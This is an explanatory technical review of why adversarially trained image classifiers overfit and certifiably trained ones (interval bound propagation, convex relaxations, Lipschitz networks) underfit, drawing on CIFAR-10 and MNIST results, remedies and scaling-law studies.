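# Underfitting in certified training and robust overfitting in adversarial training

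## What do underfitting and overfitting mean for a network trained to resist perturbations?

A neural network that classifies an image correctly can fail when someone alters the image by an amount too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples and have two broad ways of training networks to resist them. Adversarial training runs an attack on each training image and trains the network on the result, which produces networks that hold up against known attacks. Certified training minimizes a provable bound on the damage any attack could do, or uses an architecture that limits how fast the network's outputs can change as the input changes. A computer can then prove for many individual images that no change up to a stated size will alter the classification.

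Both kinds of network do worse on new images than their designers would like, apparently for different reasons. An adversarially trained network usually fits its training images well, even under attack, but does much worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. Many certifiably trained networks have low accuracy even on their training images, which is called underfitting. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, describe underfitting as poor performance on the training data and list several causes: a class of models too restrictive for the task, regularization that is too strong, or too little training. Any of these could apply to a certified network. Telling them apart is harder than in ordinary machine learning because "accuracy" has several meanings when inputs can be attacked.

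### The worst case inside a ball

For an image x with label y, the perturbation ball contains every input x + δ whose change δ has size at most ε, the perturbation radius. The norm determines how size is measured. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, while the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. With colour values scaled to run from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 lets an attacker change every value in the image at once, each by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps.

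Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote robust training as a min-max problem:

minimize over θ: E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where the maximum runs over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) and E is the average over the data distribution. The attacker solves the inner maximization and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice nobody has the whole distribution, so training minimizes the sum over a finite training set, which makes overfitting possible. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) states the problem in this finite form.

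The inner maximum is generally too expensive to compute exactly, so both families of methods replace it with something cheaper.

Adversarial training usually relies on projected gradient descent (PGD). The attack starts at a random point in the ball, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves back into the ball if the step went outside, and repeats. Every point it reaches is in the ball, so the loss it finds can never exceed the true maximum. This lower estimate often seems to be a good one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. That does not rule out a rare point with a much higher loss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten "eight" that a network still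 classified correctly after 200 PGD steps with ten restarts, although an exhaustive search of the same ball found a version that the network classified as a "two".

In its basic form, certified training minimizes an upper bound on the maximum. If the bound is low for an image, the network is robust on that image, but if it is high, either the network is weak there or the bound is loose, and the bound alone isn't enough to determine which.

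The same sandwich holds for accuracies, with the order reversed. For a given network, set of images, norm and radius:

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

An image with a valid proof is robust, so certified accuracy can't exceed robust accuracy. A robust image survives every attack, so robust accuracy can't exceed accuracy under attack. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2022) state the first of these inequalities, for the interval bounds described below, in *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation*. The ordering depends only on how the network is evaluated, so it holds for any training method.

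The distance between the two ends can be tiny or enormous. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, trained one convolutional architecture by many methods on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their test results at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 sort the images into four groups:

| Training method | Wrong with no attack | Right, but an attack succeeds | Neither broken nor proved | Certified |
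|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 21.3% | 42.8% | 35.9% | about 0% |
| Interval bounds (IBP) | 51.5% | 13.0% | 0.2% | 35.3% |
| Weighted mix of PGD and IBP losses (MTL-IBP) | 45.7% | 18.3% | 0.6% | 35.4% |

The first two networks have nearly the same accuracy under attack, 35.9% and 35.5%, but very different certified accuracy. The first network's "about 0%" is somewhat uncertain, because it means only that the verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Some of the 35.9% of images that withstood the attack may well be robust.

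The interval-trained network shows the opposite pattern. Almost every image it classifies correctly under attack is also proved robust, so the looseness of the final verification adds almost nothing to its certified error. Most of that error comes from misclassifying unaltered images.

The third row belongs to a newer group of methods whose training loss is no longer an upper bound, so it gives no guarantee, and a verifier must supply the proofs after training. These methods tend to do better than pure bound-based training, though at this radius the difference in certified accuracy is slight.

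### Two deterministic ways to get a certificate

The simplest bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP). It replaces each number in the network with an interval that must contain it, starting from the pixel intervals [x − ε, x + ε], and carries the intervals forward layer by layer. Write an interval vector as a centre μ and a radius r. For a linear layer Wx + b, the rule in Gowal and colleagues' paper is:

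new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

where |W| is the weight matrix with every entry made positive. A ReLU, the common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, is easier still. Apply it to each end of the interval, so that [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

Mao and colleagues' benchmark paper gives the toy example y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [−2, 2], so its ReLU lies in [0, 2]. Subtracting that from 2 gives [0, 2] again, which proves that y is never negative.

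For a classifier, the last step builds a worst-case set of class scores, in which the correct class gets the lower end of its interval and every other class gets the upper end. If the correct class still has the highest score, the image is certified. During training, these scores go into the usual classification loss. Computing the bounds takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, which is a large part of the method's appeal.

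IBP's intervals discard the relationships between neurons. Two neurons may depend on the same pixel and never reach their extremes together, but IBP treats every combination as possible. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) shows a small two-layer network in which the wrong class's score minus the right class's score never rises above −0.3 in the input region, so the network is robust there. IBP's upper bound on that difference is 0.6, so IBP cannot certify the region. The paper measures this loss of precision with a ratio called propagation tightness, which equals 1 when IBP loses none. Convex relaxations, which enclose each activation function in a convex region, usually give tighter bounds but take more computation.

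The other deterministic route builds the limit into the network. A function g is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 norm if

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖₂ ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂ for all x and x′,

so the output never moves further than the input does. Chaining functions multiplies their Lipschitz constants, so a designer who makes every layer 1-Lipschitz gets a 1-Lipschitz network. The certificate then needs only the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. The network is provably robust at radius ε if

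margin > √2·ε.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved a general version for networks with any known Lipschitz constant. The √2 appears because the margin is the difference between two scores. An attacker who can move the output vector by at most ε shrinks that difference most by lowering one score by ε/√2 and raising the other by the same amount, for a total of √2·ε. At the common ℓ2 radius of 36/255, or 0.14, the margin has to exceed about 0.20. Checking this takes one ordinary pass through the network, without running an attack or computing intervals.

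Tsuzuku and colleagues also point out that constant functions become the best solution when the required radius is extremely large. A constant classifier is a clear case of underfitting, since it is useless despite being perfectly robust. Their training method interpolates between a constant function and an expressive but very unsmooth one. Experiments are needed to determine how close to constant a network becomes at a realistic radius.

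Another method, randomized smoothing, classifies an input by a vote over many noisy copies of it. Its certificate holds only with high probability, so the method is peripheral to this subject.

### Three measurements

Three quantities describe how a network fits under a chosen criterion, which is either accuracy under a specified attack or certified accuracy from a specified verifier. Papers often conflate these three quantities.

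**Training accuracy** is the share of training images that pass the criterion, and a network underfits when this share is low. For IBP, Wang and colleagues count a training image as correct only if the lower bound on its margin is above zero. An image can therefore count as wrong even if the network classifies the unaltered version correctly.

**The generalization gap** is training accuracy minus test accuracy, both measured by the same criterion. Strictly, as Bandeira and colleagues explain, the gap compares loss on the training set with expected loss over the whole population, which the test set only estimates. Test-set noise and repeated use of the same test images can both distort that estimate. *Does Order Matter* (2026) defines the robust gap as robust population risk minus robust risk on the training sample, whereas *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*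 (2024) plots robust training accuracy minus robust test accuracy.

**The drop from best to last checkpoint** measures how much worse a network performs at the end of training than at its best checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training. Rice and colleagues coined the term "robust overfitting" for test performance that peaks and then declines while the training loss keeps falling. On CIFAR-10, they saw robust test error rise from 43.2% at its best to 51.4% at the end. Choosing the best checkpoint by its test score leaks information from the test set, so a fair comparison requires choosing it on held-out validation images.

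Training accuracy and the gap add up in a simple way:

test error = training error + generalization gap.

Applying this identity at two checkpoints relates the drop to the gap. If test error rises by 8 points between the best and last checkpoints while training error falls by 20, the gap has widened by 28. Robust overfitting therefore always involves a growing gap. The gap can also grow without robust overfitting, since test error doesn't change if training error falls by 35 points and the gap widens by 35. Something like this often happens in ordinary deep learning, which is why Rice and colleagues found the decline under adversarial training surprising. The absence of a drop doesn't prove a good fit, since a network whose training accuracy stays low throughout may also show no drop.

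Two hypothetical models show why the split matters. Both reach 40% certified accuracy on the test set, but Model A reaches 45% on its training set and Model B reaches 90%.

- Model A: 60% test error = 55% training error + a gap of 5 points.
- Model B: 60% test error = 10% training error + a gap of 50 points.

Closing the gap between Model A's training and test accuracy would raise its test accuracy to only 45% if its training accuracy stayed the same. Model A needs a better fit, which might come from a tighter bound, weaker regularization, a more expressive architecture or a longer and gentler training schedule. Adding regularization to narrow the gap could easily make the model worse. Model B already fits its training set, and a perfect fit would add at most 10 points. It would benefit more from more data, data augmentation, stronger regularization or stopping training earlier.

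This accounting does not predict what an intervention will do. For example, lowering Model A's training error by 20 points may widen its gap by 15. The two certified figures also don't show whether some of the training error comes from the verifier failing to prove that the model is robust when it is. If Model A classifies 80% of its training images correctly under a strong attack, up to 35 points of its training error may be missing proofs, so the first thing to try is a stronger verifier, before retraining the model.

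### What can distort a training-set figure

Data augmentation is the easiest confound to overlook. Most image classifiers train on randomly cropped, flipped or partly blanked copies of the data, which makes the training set harder to fit. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks on a version of CIFAR-10 reduced to its 16 directions of greatest variation. Certified training accuracy was 64% with augmentation and 97% without it. The architecture therefore had enough capacity to fit this data, though the 64% alone might suggest otherwise.

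Regularization can hide overfitting in much the same way. While building their benchmark, Mao and colleagues found that hyperparameters from earlier certified-training papers often led to strong overfitting, so they increased a penalty on the size of the weights until training and validation performance roughly matched. This is reasonable for a benchmark, but it means that a small gap between training and validation performance in those networks partly reflects the experimenters' choice of penalty.

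The measured gap between training and test error also depends on the verifier. Gowal and colleagues evaluated one CIFAR-10 network at radius 2/255 and found a verified test error of 55.88% with IBP alone and 49.98% with an exact solver, with a fallback for cases where it ran out of time. At 8/255, the two methods differed by only half a point. If a paper scored training images with IBP and test images with the solver, the mismatch alone would shrink the apparent gap at the smaller radius by almost six points. A network with a true gap of five points would then appear to do better on test images than on training images. Researchers might mix verifiers this way because the IBP bounds are already available during training, while running the solver on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, could take up to about 579 days on one machine.

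Accuracy also falls as the radius grows, and the training radius need not match the test radius. Gowal and colleagues trained a network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4. Its verified test error was 4.48% at radius 0.2, 8.05% at 0.3 and 14.88% at 0.4. Comparing training accuracy at 0.4 with test accuracy at 0.3 would understate the gap between training and test accuracy. Many certified-training schedules also start at radius zero and raise it gradually, so the early part of a training curve reflects an easier problem than the final part.

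Differences of norm cause the largest mismatch of all, because the numbers look so alike. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes d = 3,072 coordinates. The ℓ∞ ball is a cube in that space, and Bandeira and colleagues give the relevant geometry: a cube with sides of length 1 has its corners √d/2 from the centre. The perturbation cube has sides of length 2ε, so its corners lie at an ℓ2 distance of

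ε·√d = (8/255) × √3072 ≈ 1.74.

The common ℓ2 radius is 36/255, or 0.14, about one-twelfth of the distance from the centre of the ℓ∞ cube to a corner. Most of a high-dimensional cube's volume is also far from its centre, and a random point in this one is typically about 1.0 away. Neither ball contains the other, though, because changing a single colour value by 0.14 stays within the ℓ2 limit but is several times the ℓ∞ limit of 0.03.

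Prach and Lampert's 61.7% certified test accuracy at ℓ2 radius 36/255 and the roughly 35% in Mao and colleagues' benchmark at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 measure robustness to different sets of perturbations, so they do not show that Lipschitz networks fit better than interval-trained ones. For the ℓ2 certificate to cover the whole ℓ∞ ball, a 1-Lipschitz network would need a margin above 2.46, instead of the 0.20 needed at ℓ2 radius 36/255.

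## How much robust accuracy does adversarial training lose to overfitting?

Rice and colleagues demonstrated robust overfitting by repeating the standard CIFAR-10 experiment, with PGD training at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, and tracking robust error on the test set throughout training. They used a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a common type of image classifier, with a width factor of 10. Training ran for 200 epochs, or passes through the training set. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, started at 0.1 and dropped tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150.

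Robust test error reached its low of 43.2% just after the first drop, and the later rise to 51.4% cost the network about one-seventh of its robust accuracy. The same thing happened on every dataset they tried:

| Dataset | Norm and radius | Best robust test error | Final robust test error | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 |
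| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 |

In a second ImageNet run, in the ℓ2 norm, robust error rose from 63.0% to 94.8%, although the paper gives three different radii for it. The ImageNet figures deserve some caution because Rice and colleagues continued training other researchers' finished models, and the error fluctuated a lot from epoch to epoch. Error on unaltered images also rose in the ℓ∞ run, from 37.0% to 50.5%, so the model was getting worse in general.

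On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, by contrast, error on unaltered images fell slightly, from 13.9% to 13.4%, while robust error rose. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found a similar pattern in individual test images. For images that were robust at the best checkpoint but not at the last, accuracy was still high when they were unaltered but fell sharply as the attack radius grew.

Rice and colleagues plot robust training error but give no number for it. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports almost 100% robust training accuracy for the same architecture, attack and radius. That experiment used no explicit regularization such as weight decay, a penalty on large weights that Rice and colleagues used, so their training error may have been somewhat higher.

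If training error was close to zero there too, the generalization gap accounts for nearly all of the final 51.4% test error. Stopping at the best checkpoint would remove only 8.2 points. Some of the remaining 43.2% is training error, because the best checkpoint fits the training images less closely than the final one, but poor generalization probably still accounts for much more error than the 8.2 points added late in training.

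### The learning rate, early stopping and network size

Robust overfitting can occur without an abrupt drop in the learning rate, even though its timing suggests that the drop causes it. Rice and colleagues tried four gentler schedules, including a linear decline and a cosine curve, and saw robust overfitting with all of them. None matched the lowest error reached with the abrupt drop. On SVHN, where training started at a rate of 0.01, robust accuracy began to fall before the first drop. A lower rate probably lets the network fit its training images more closely, which helps on new images for a few epochs and then hurts.

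The simplest remedy is to stop training before the network overfits. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 training images to choose a checkpoint for a pre-activation ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, and got a robust test error of 46.9%. Choosing the checkpoint by test error instead gave 46.7%, only 0.2 percentage points lower.

Early stopping also cast doubt on the gains reported in a good deal of earlier work. Plain PGD training with early stopping reached a robust error of 42.3%, compared with a published 43.4% for TRADES under the same architecture and evaluation attack. TRADES, which balances accuracy on unaltered images against robustness, had seemed a substantial advance over plain PGD training. Its published figure came from an early checkpoint, and when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end, its error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%.

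Rice and colleagues varied the width of their Wide ResNet and found a large decline in robust accuracy at every size where they looked for one. The widest network they could run, with a width factor of 20, had a best robust error of 41.8% and a final error of 48.8%, both lower than the original network's. Its error rose by 7.0 points, only slightly less than the original's 8.2, even though it had more parameters with which to memorize. Adding parameters and training longer both allow a closer fit to the training set, but adding parameters improved robustness on new images, while training longer reduced it.

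### Competing explanations

Dong and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to the labels. A standard "one-hot" label gives the correct class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. They argue that when an image lies close to the boundary between two classes, its worst-case versions should have a less confident label. A network trained to be certain about these versions eventually memorizes them and becomes less robust on other images.

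Two networks trained from different random starting points largely agreed on which training images were hard, with a rank correlation of 0.85, so difficulty seems to be a property of the images. Robust overfitting disappeared when the training radius was small enough. Temporal ensembling also cut the fall in accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack from 7.7 points to 1.0. This technique adds a penalty that pulls each prediction towards a running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image.

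This evidence fits the hypothesis but doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. A smaller radius makes the whole problem easier, and the penalty discourages overconfidence on every image, including those whose labels are fine.

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, ran a more direct test by removing training images whose loss fell within chosen ranges, while keeping the radius at 8/255. Removing low-loss images from the beginning of training prevented the decline in robust accuracy, but removing high-loss images shortly before the decline, for example at epoch 100, did not. They concluded that the harm comes from images on which the attack has become too weak to challenge the network.

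This seems to contradict Dong and colleagues, whose hard images have high loss, but the two findings may conflict less than they seem to. Yu and colleagues traced most of the harm to images whose loss became low after the learning rate dropped, as would happen to an image the network had just memorized. Deleting images whenever their loss gets low also keeps the network from fitting any image very closely, which would probably stop overfitting under almost any theory. The failed deletion is stronger evidence against Dong and colleagues' explanation. If a small set of very hard images caused the decline, removing them before the network memorized them should have helped.

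A third account concerns the features the network learns. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, distinguish features that belong to one class from features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels help to tell a truck from a frog, but they also raise the score for "car", which training with one-hot labels penalizes. Wei and colleagues propose that a network learns both kinds of feature early on, then drops the shared ones when it has no other way to reduce its training loss.

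To measure this, they used the fact that a class score is a sum of contributions from the network's final layer of features:

score of class i = g₁W[i,1] + g₂W[i,2] + … + gₙW[i,n]

Here gⱼ is the strength of feature j in the image and W[i,j] is its weight for class i. They averaged these contributions over attacked test images of each class and computed the cosine similarity between every pair of classes. Their index of shared-feature use is the sum of the positive similarities. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the index fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the last, while robust accuracy fell from 47.8% to 42.5%. Averaged over the 90 ordered pairs of classes, the index fell from about 0.28 to 0.10 per pair.

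Wei and colleagues then varied the training radius. At 2/255, overfitting was much weaker and the best and last checkpoints showed no significant difference in shared features. Overfitting and the difference in shared features both grew as the radius rose to 8/255. Beyond that, overfitting weakened again, with robust accuracy falling by 5.3 points at 8/255, 4.6 at 12/255 and 3.2 at 16/255. Wei and colleagues' explanation is that networks trained at very large radii learn fewer shared features, so they have fewer to lose. When the labels were changed through knowledge distillation, in which a network learns partly from another network's graded predictions, the best and last checkpoints used shared features to a similar extent.

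The account covers more of the evidence than competing accounts do, but it rests on correlations because Wei and colleagues never manipulated shared features directly. The index is also an incomplete guide to robustness. In their results, the index was 16.7 and robust accuracy was 36.9% after ten epochs, but the final network had a much lower index and higher accuracy.

Their theoretical model has a related limit. It averages the loss over the whole data distribution instead of a finite training set, so it cannot explain why extra data helps. The model is a linear classifier for three classes, with one feature for each class and one shared by each pair of classes. They prove that above a certain radius, minimizing the robust loss sets the weight on the shared features to zero, even though a positive weight would give higher robust accuracy.

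*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the min-max objective, in which the attacker maximizes the same loss that the trainer minimizes. It proposes having the attacker maximize the negative margin instead, which is the amount by which a wrong class's score exceeds the correct one's. It says in one place that this change eliminates robust overfitting and in another that it mitigates it. If the result holds widely, memorization can't fully explain robust overfitting, since the change leaves the training images and their labels the same.

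### What the remedies recover

Most remedies for robust overfitting make it harder for a network to fit its training images with high confidence, so they may not suit a network that underfits.

Rice and colleagues first tried standard remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18. Cutout, which blanks out part of each training image, gave a final robust error of 48.8%. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels, gave 49.1%. Both were worse than the 46.9% from early stopping, and combining either with early stopping added little. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights gave 53.0%. For a penalty on their squares, the paper gives 55.2% in one table and 51.4% in another. Weak penalties did not stop the decline in robust accuracy, and strong ones damaged the network.

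Later methods did better, as the table below shows. It gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that estimates robust accuracy more reliably than PGD alone. All the networks are ResNet-18s or close variants. The last row comes from *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), which treats ReBAT as the previous state of the art for combining accuracy and robustness.

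| Training method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint | Drop (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.74% | 41.84% | 5.90 | Dong and colleagues |
| Label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% | 4.63 | Dong and colleagues |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 50.42% | 49.83% | 0.59 | Dong and colleagues |
| Temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% | 0.97 | Dong and colleagues |
| Weight perturbation for low-loss images | 50.70% | 50.32% | 0.38 | Yu and colleagues |
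| ReBAT | 50.72% | 50.70% | 0.02 | *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* |

Label smoothing moves the same small amount of probability from the correct class to the others for every image. It removed only about a fifth of the drop. Distillation and temporal ensembling, which adapt the target to each image, removed most of the drop. Weight averaging keeps a running average of the network's weights during training. Dong and colleagues tested it only together with distillation, so their comparison cannot separate the two effects.

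Weight perturbation favours flat solutions, where the loss stays low even if the weights shift a little. At each step, it moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss and computes the update from there. The original version, adversarial weight perturbation, reaches 50.09% accuracy under AutoAttack in *Robust Alignment*'s (2026) comparison. Yu and colleagues choose the perturbation using only images whose loss is below 1.5, meaning the correct class has a probability of at least 22%.

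They also tried scaling up the loss on those images. Accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 52.3% to 56.9%, and the decline from best to last checkpoint almost vanished, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 48.0% to 28.1%. A flat test curve is therefore weak evidence of success unless it was measured with a strong attack.

The best-checkpoint column shows that these methods add little to early stopping. Plain PGD training reaches 47.7% robust accuracy at its best checkpoint, and the other methods improve on that by at most about three points. They nearly eliminate the late decline, but about half of the test images are still misclassified under attack.

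### Generated data and the limits of scale

More data has a much larger effect. Theoretical work reviewed in *Does Order Matter* found that robust learning can need significantly more labelled data than ordinary learning, even in simple models of the data. In experiments by Rice and colleagues, adding 500,000 images labelled by an ordinary classifier reduced the best robust error from 46.7% to 40.2%. With the extra images, test error fluctuated by almost ten points between checkpoints but no longer climbed steadily.

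Researchers now use image generators to make far larger training sets. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained the same vision transformer for the same number of epochs with different shares of generated images. With only the original CIFAR-10 images, it reached 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack and 77.2% on unaltered images. When nine-tenths of the images came from a pool of 50 million generated ones, those figures rose to 73.8% and 94.4%.

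That 17-point gain is far larger than any in the table of remedies. Part of it may come from avoiding the decline in robust accuracy late in training, because Wu and colleagues always tested the last checkpoint. Vision transformers also tend to need more data than convolutional networks, so the gain for a Wide ResNet could be smaller.

Longer training improved robust accuracy in these experiments. A larger transformer, trained without early stopping, reached 72.17% under AutoAttack after 2,000 epochs and 74.97% after 10,000. This suggests that long adversarial training does not inevitably cause robust overfitting, which seems to require repeated training on a small set of images.

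Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, asked how far this approach can go. They trained Wide ResNets of eight sizes on generated datasets of different sizes and qualities, mostly showing each image to a network only once. For perfect generated images, one of their fitted laws has the form

loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E

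where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. With good generated data, the most efficient use of computing power is to increase N and D at about the same rate.

The law implied that the previous record-holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of that size on more data, with the same training budget, and raised AutoAttack accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59%. Their largest run used 300 million unique generated images and reached 73.71% AutoAttack accuracy and 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images.

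They predict a plateau near 90%. Matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with a little over 10²¹ for their best model. The plateau may partly reflect invalid images in the test. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 attacked images that the best model got wrong, and the team judged 727 of them invalid because the attack had obscured the original object or made it look like another class. Assuming that people would correctly classify all the images the model got right, average human accuracy would be 90.46%. Three people are a small sample, but the result suggests that 100% is the wrong target at this radius.

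Progress at the top of the rankings has been slow since then. The 73.71% model ranks first for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June 2026. A modified version of the model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%. Wu and colleagues' 74.97% is higher than the leading entry's score, but a stronger attack could lower it too.

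### Failures that appear on the training set

Adversarial training can also underfit. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network trained against PGD on handwritten digits predicted the same class for every image, although it classified them accurately after ordinary training. Rice and colleagues produced milder underfitting with strong weight penalties, which made the robust training and test curves coincide at a high error. They also saw no late decline in robust test accuracy when they trained a ResNet-18 with TRADES on a short schedule, which they attributed to stopping early and the network's smaller capacity.

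But a network can have low training accuracy even when it is large enough to fit the data. Dong and colleagues gave every CIFAR-10 image a random label, so a network could succeed only by memorizing. PGD training failed to fit these labels, but the network was large enough, because TRADES fitted almost all of them with the same architecture, even under attack.

The difference came from optimization. Part of the TRADES loss uses unaltered images, which the network learns first. PGD training uses only attacked images, and its gradients change abruptly as the weights move. Dong and colleagues derived a bound on this change with an extra term of 2εK, where ε is the attack radius and K measures how strongly the gradient depends on the input. The bound therefore allows larger gradient changes at larger radii. When they started with the loss on unaltered images and gradually switched to the loss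 on attacked ones, PGD training fitted the random labels too.

Catastrophic overfitting, a separate problem from robust overfitting, affects fast methods that attack each training image with a single large step. At some point in training, the network learns to resist that attack but remains vulnerable to stronger ones, and its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to nearly zero. Because the failure comes from a weak training attack, running PGD on a few training images is enough to reveal it. Robust overfitting appears even under the attack used in training, but only on new images.

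Robust overfitting can occur without catastrophic overfitting. In single-step training, Rice and colleagues triggered catastrophic overfitting with a step size of 10/255 and avoided it with 7/255. At the smaller step size, robust test error still rose from a low of 53.7% to 59.8% at the end of training.

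## Do networks trained on interval bounds or convex relaxations fit their own training data?

An adversarially trained network can correctly classify almost all of its CIFAR-10 training images under attack. The comparable measure for a certifiably trained network is its certified error on the training set, but most papers on interval bounds and convex relaxations report only test results. Several others plot training error without stating the values. The most direct measurement comes from a very small problem.

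### Two digits and a very wide network

Wang and colleagues used IBP to train networks to tell handwritten twos from fives in MNIST. They gave each network one hidden layer and trained it for 70 epochs at a fixed radius ε. At ε = 0.04, the IBP training error stayed far above zero even at a width of 80,000, the largest that fit on their graphics card. Ordinary training gave lower error at the same widths. At larger radii, networks of width 2,000 and 5,000 ended with a training error close to 50%, no better than guessing.

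The experiment accompanies a theorem about IBP training of two-layer ReLU networks that start from random weights and train only the first layer, using gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. The theorem shows that the IBP training error reaches zero with probability at least 1 − δ if the radius is small enough, the network is wide enough, and no perturbation can make two training images parallel as vectors.

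The proof compares the time that training needs with the time it has. Let n be the number of training images, d the number of pixels, and λ₀ the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix that describes how independently the network can adjust its outputs on different images. While the weights stay close to their starting values, the IBP loss L shrinks exponentially with time t:

L(t) ≤ exp(2L(0)) · L(0) · exp(−λ₀t/2)

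In a wider network each neuron's weights move less, so the guarantee lasts longer. The time available grows in proportion to √m. But a wider network also starts with a higher IBP loss, because the uncertainty in its neurons adds up, and this part of the starting loss grows in proportion to ε√m. A higher starting loss takes longer to remove. Together, these facts give the condition

(A − Bε) · √m > C

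with A = c₁δλ₀² / (d^1.5 · n³) and B = c₂nd/δ, where c₁ and c₂ are constants and C does not depend on the width. In ordinary training ε is zero, so a large enough m always satisfies the condition. Once ε reaches A/B, no width does. The proof also needs a second upper limit on ε. (The printed theorem differs a little from its proof, which gives n⁴ instead of n³ in the first limit on ε and a minus sign instead of a plus in the required width.)

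Wang and colleagues showed that these limits are sufficient for convergence, but not that they are necessary. The limits are also extremely small. MNIST images have 784 pixels and the training set contains about 11,000 twos and fives, so the first limit has d^2.5 · n⁴, or roughly 3 × 10²³, in its denominator. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing at 0.04 or at any other radius that researchers use in practice, including radii at which IBP works well.

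IBP works well on MNIST at radii much larger than 0.04. In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, a seven-layer convolutional network trained with IBP on all ten digits had a certified test error of 1.7% at radius 0.1 and 6.2% at 0.3. They used no data augmentation on MNIST, so the training error was probably no higher than the test error. Their network also had a special initialization, batch normalization and a radius that rose gradually over the first 20 epochs. Wang and colleagues' network did underfit at 0.04, but probably because it was shallow and trained at a fixed radius.

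### Training curves for convex relaxations

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks on a tighter bound than IBP's. If a ReLU's input could be either positive or negative, they replaced its bent graph with the smallest triangle containing it. This turns the search for the worst case into a linear program, and a single backward pass through a slightly modified network gives a bound on the answer.

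This loss can reach a perfect fit on a toy problem. Wong and Kolter scattered 12 points in a square, at least 0.16 apart, gave them random labels and trained a network with four hidden layers at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.08. The certified training error fell to zero, even though the balls around the points almost touched.

Wong and Kolter also plotted training and test curves for real data, but reported numbers only for the test set. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the final certified test error was 5.82%, compared with 4.11% under a PGD attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, certified test error was 34.53%. They saw no overfitting on Fashion-MNIST and suspected that the network was too small. They drew a similar conclusion from the SVHN house numbers, where certified test error was about 41% at a radius of only 0.01. Training error on SVHN rose as they increased the radius from 0.001,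 but this would happen with almost any network because the task gets harder. The fit can be judged only from the end of the curve, where training and test used the same radius.

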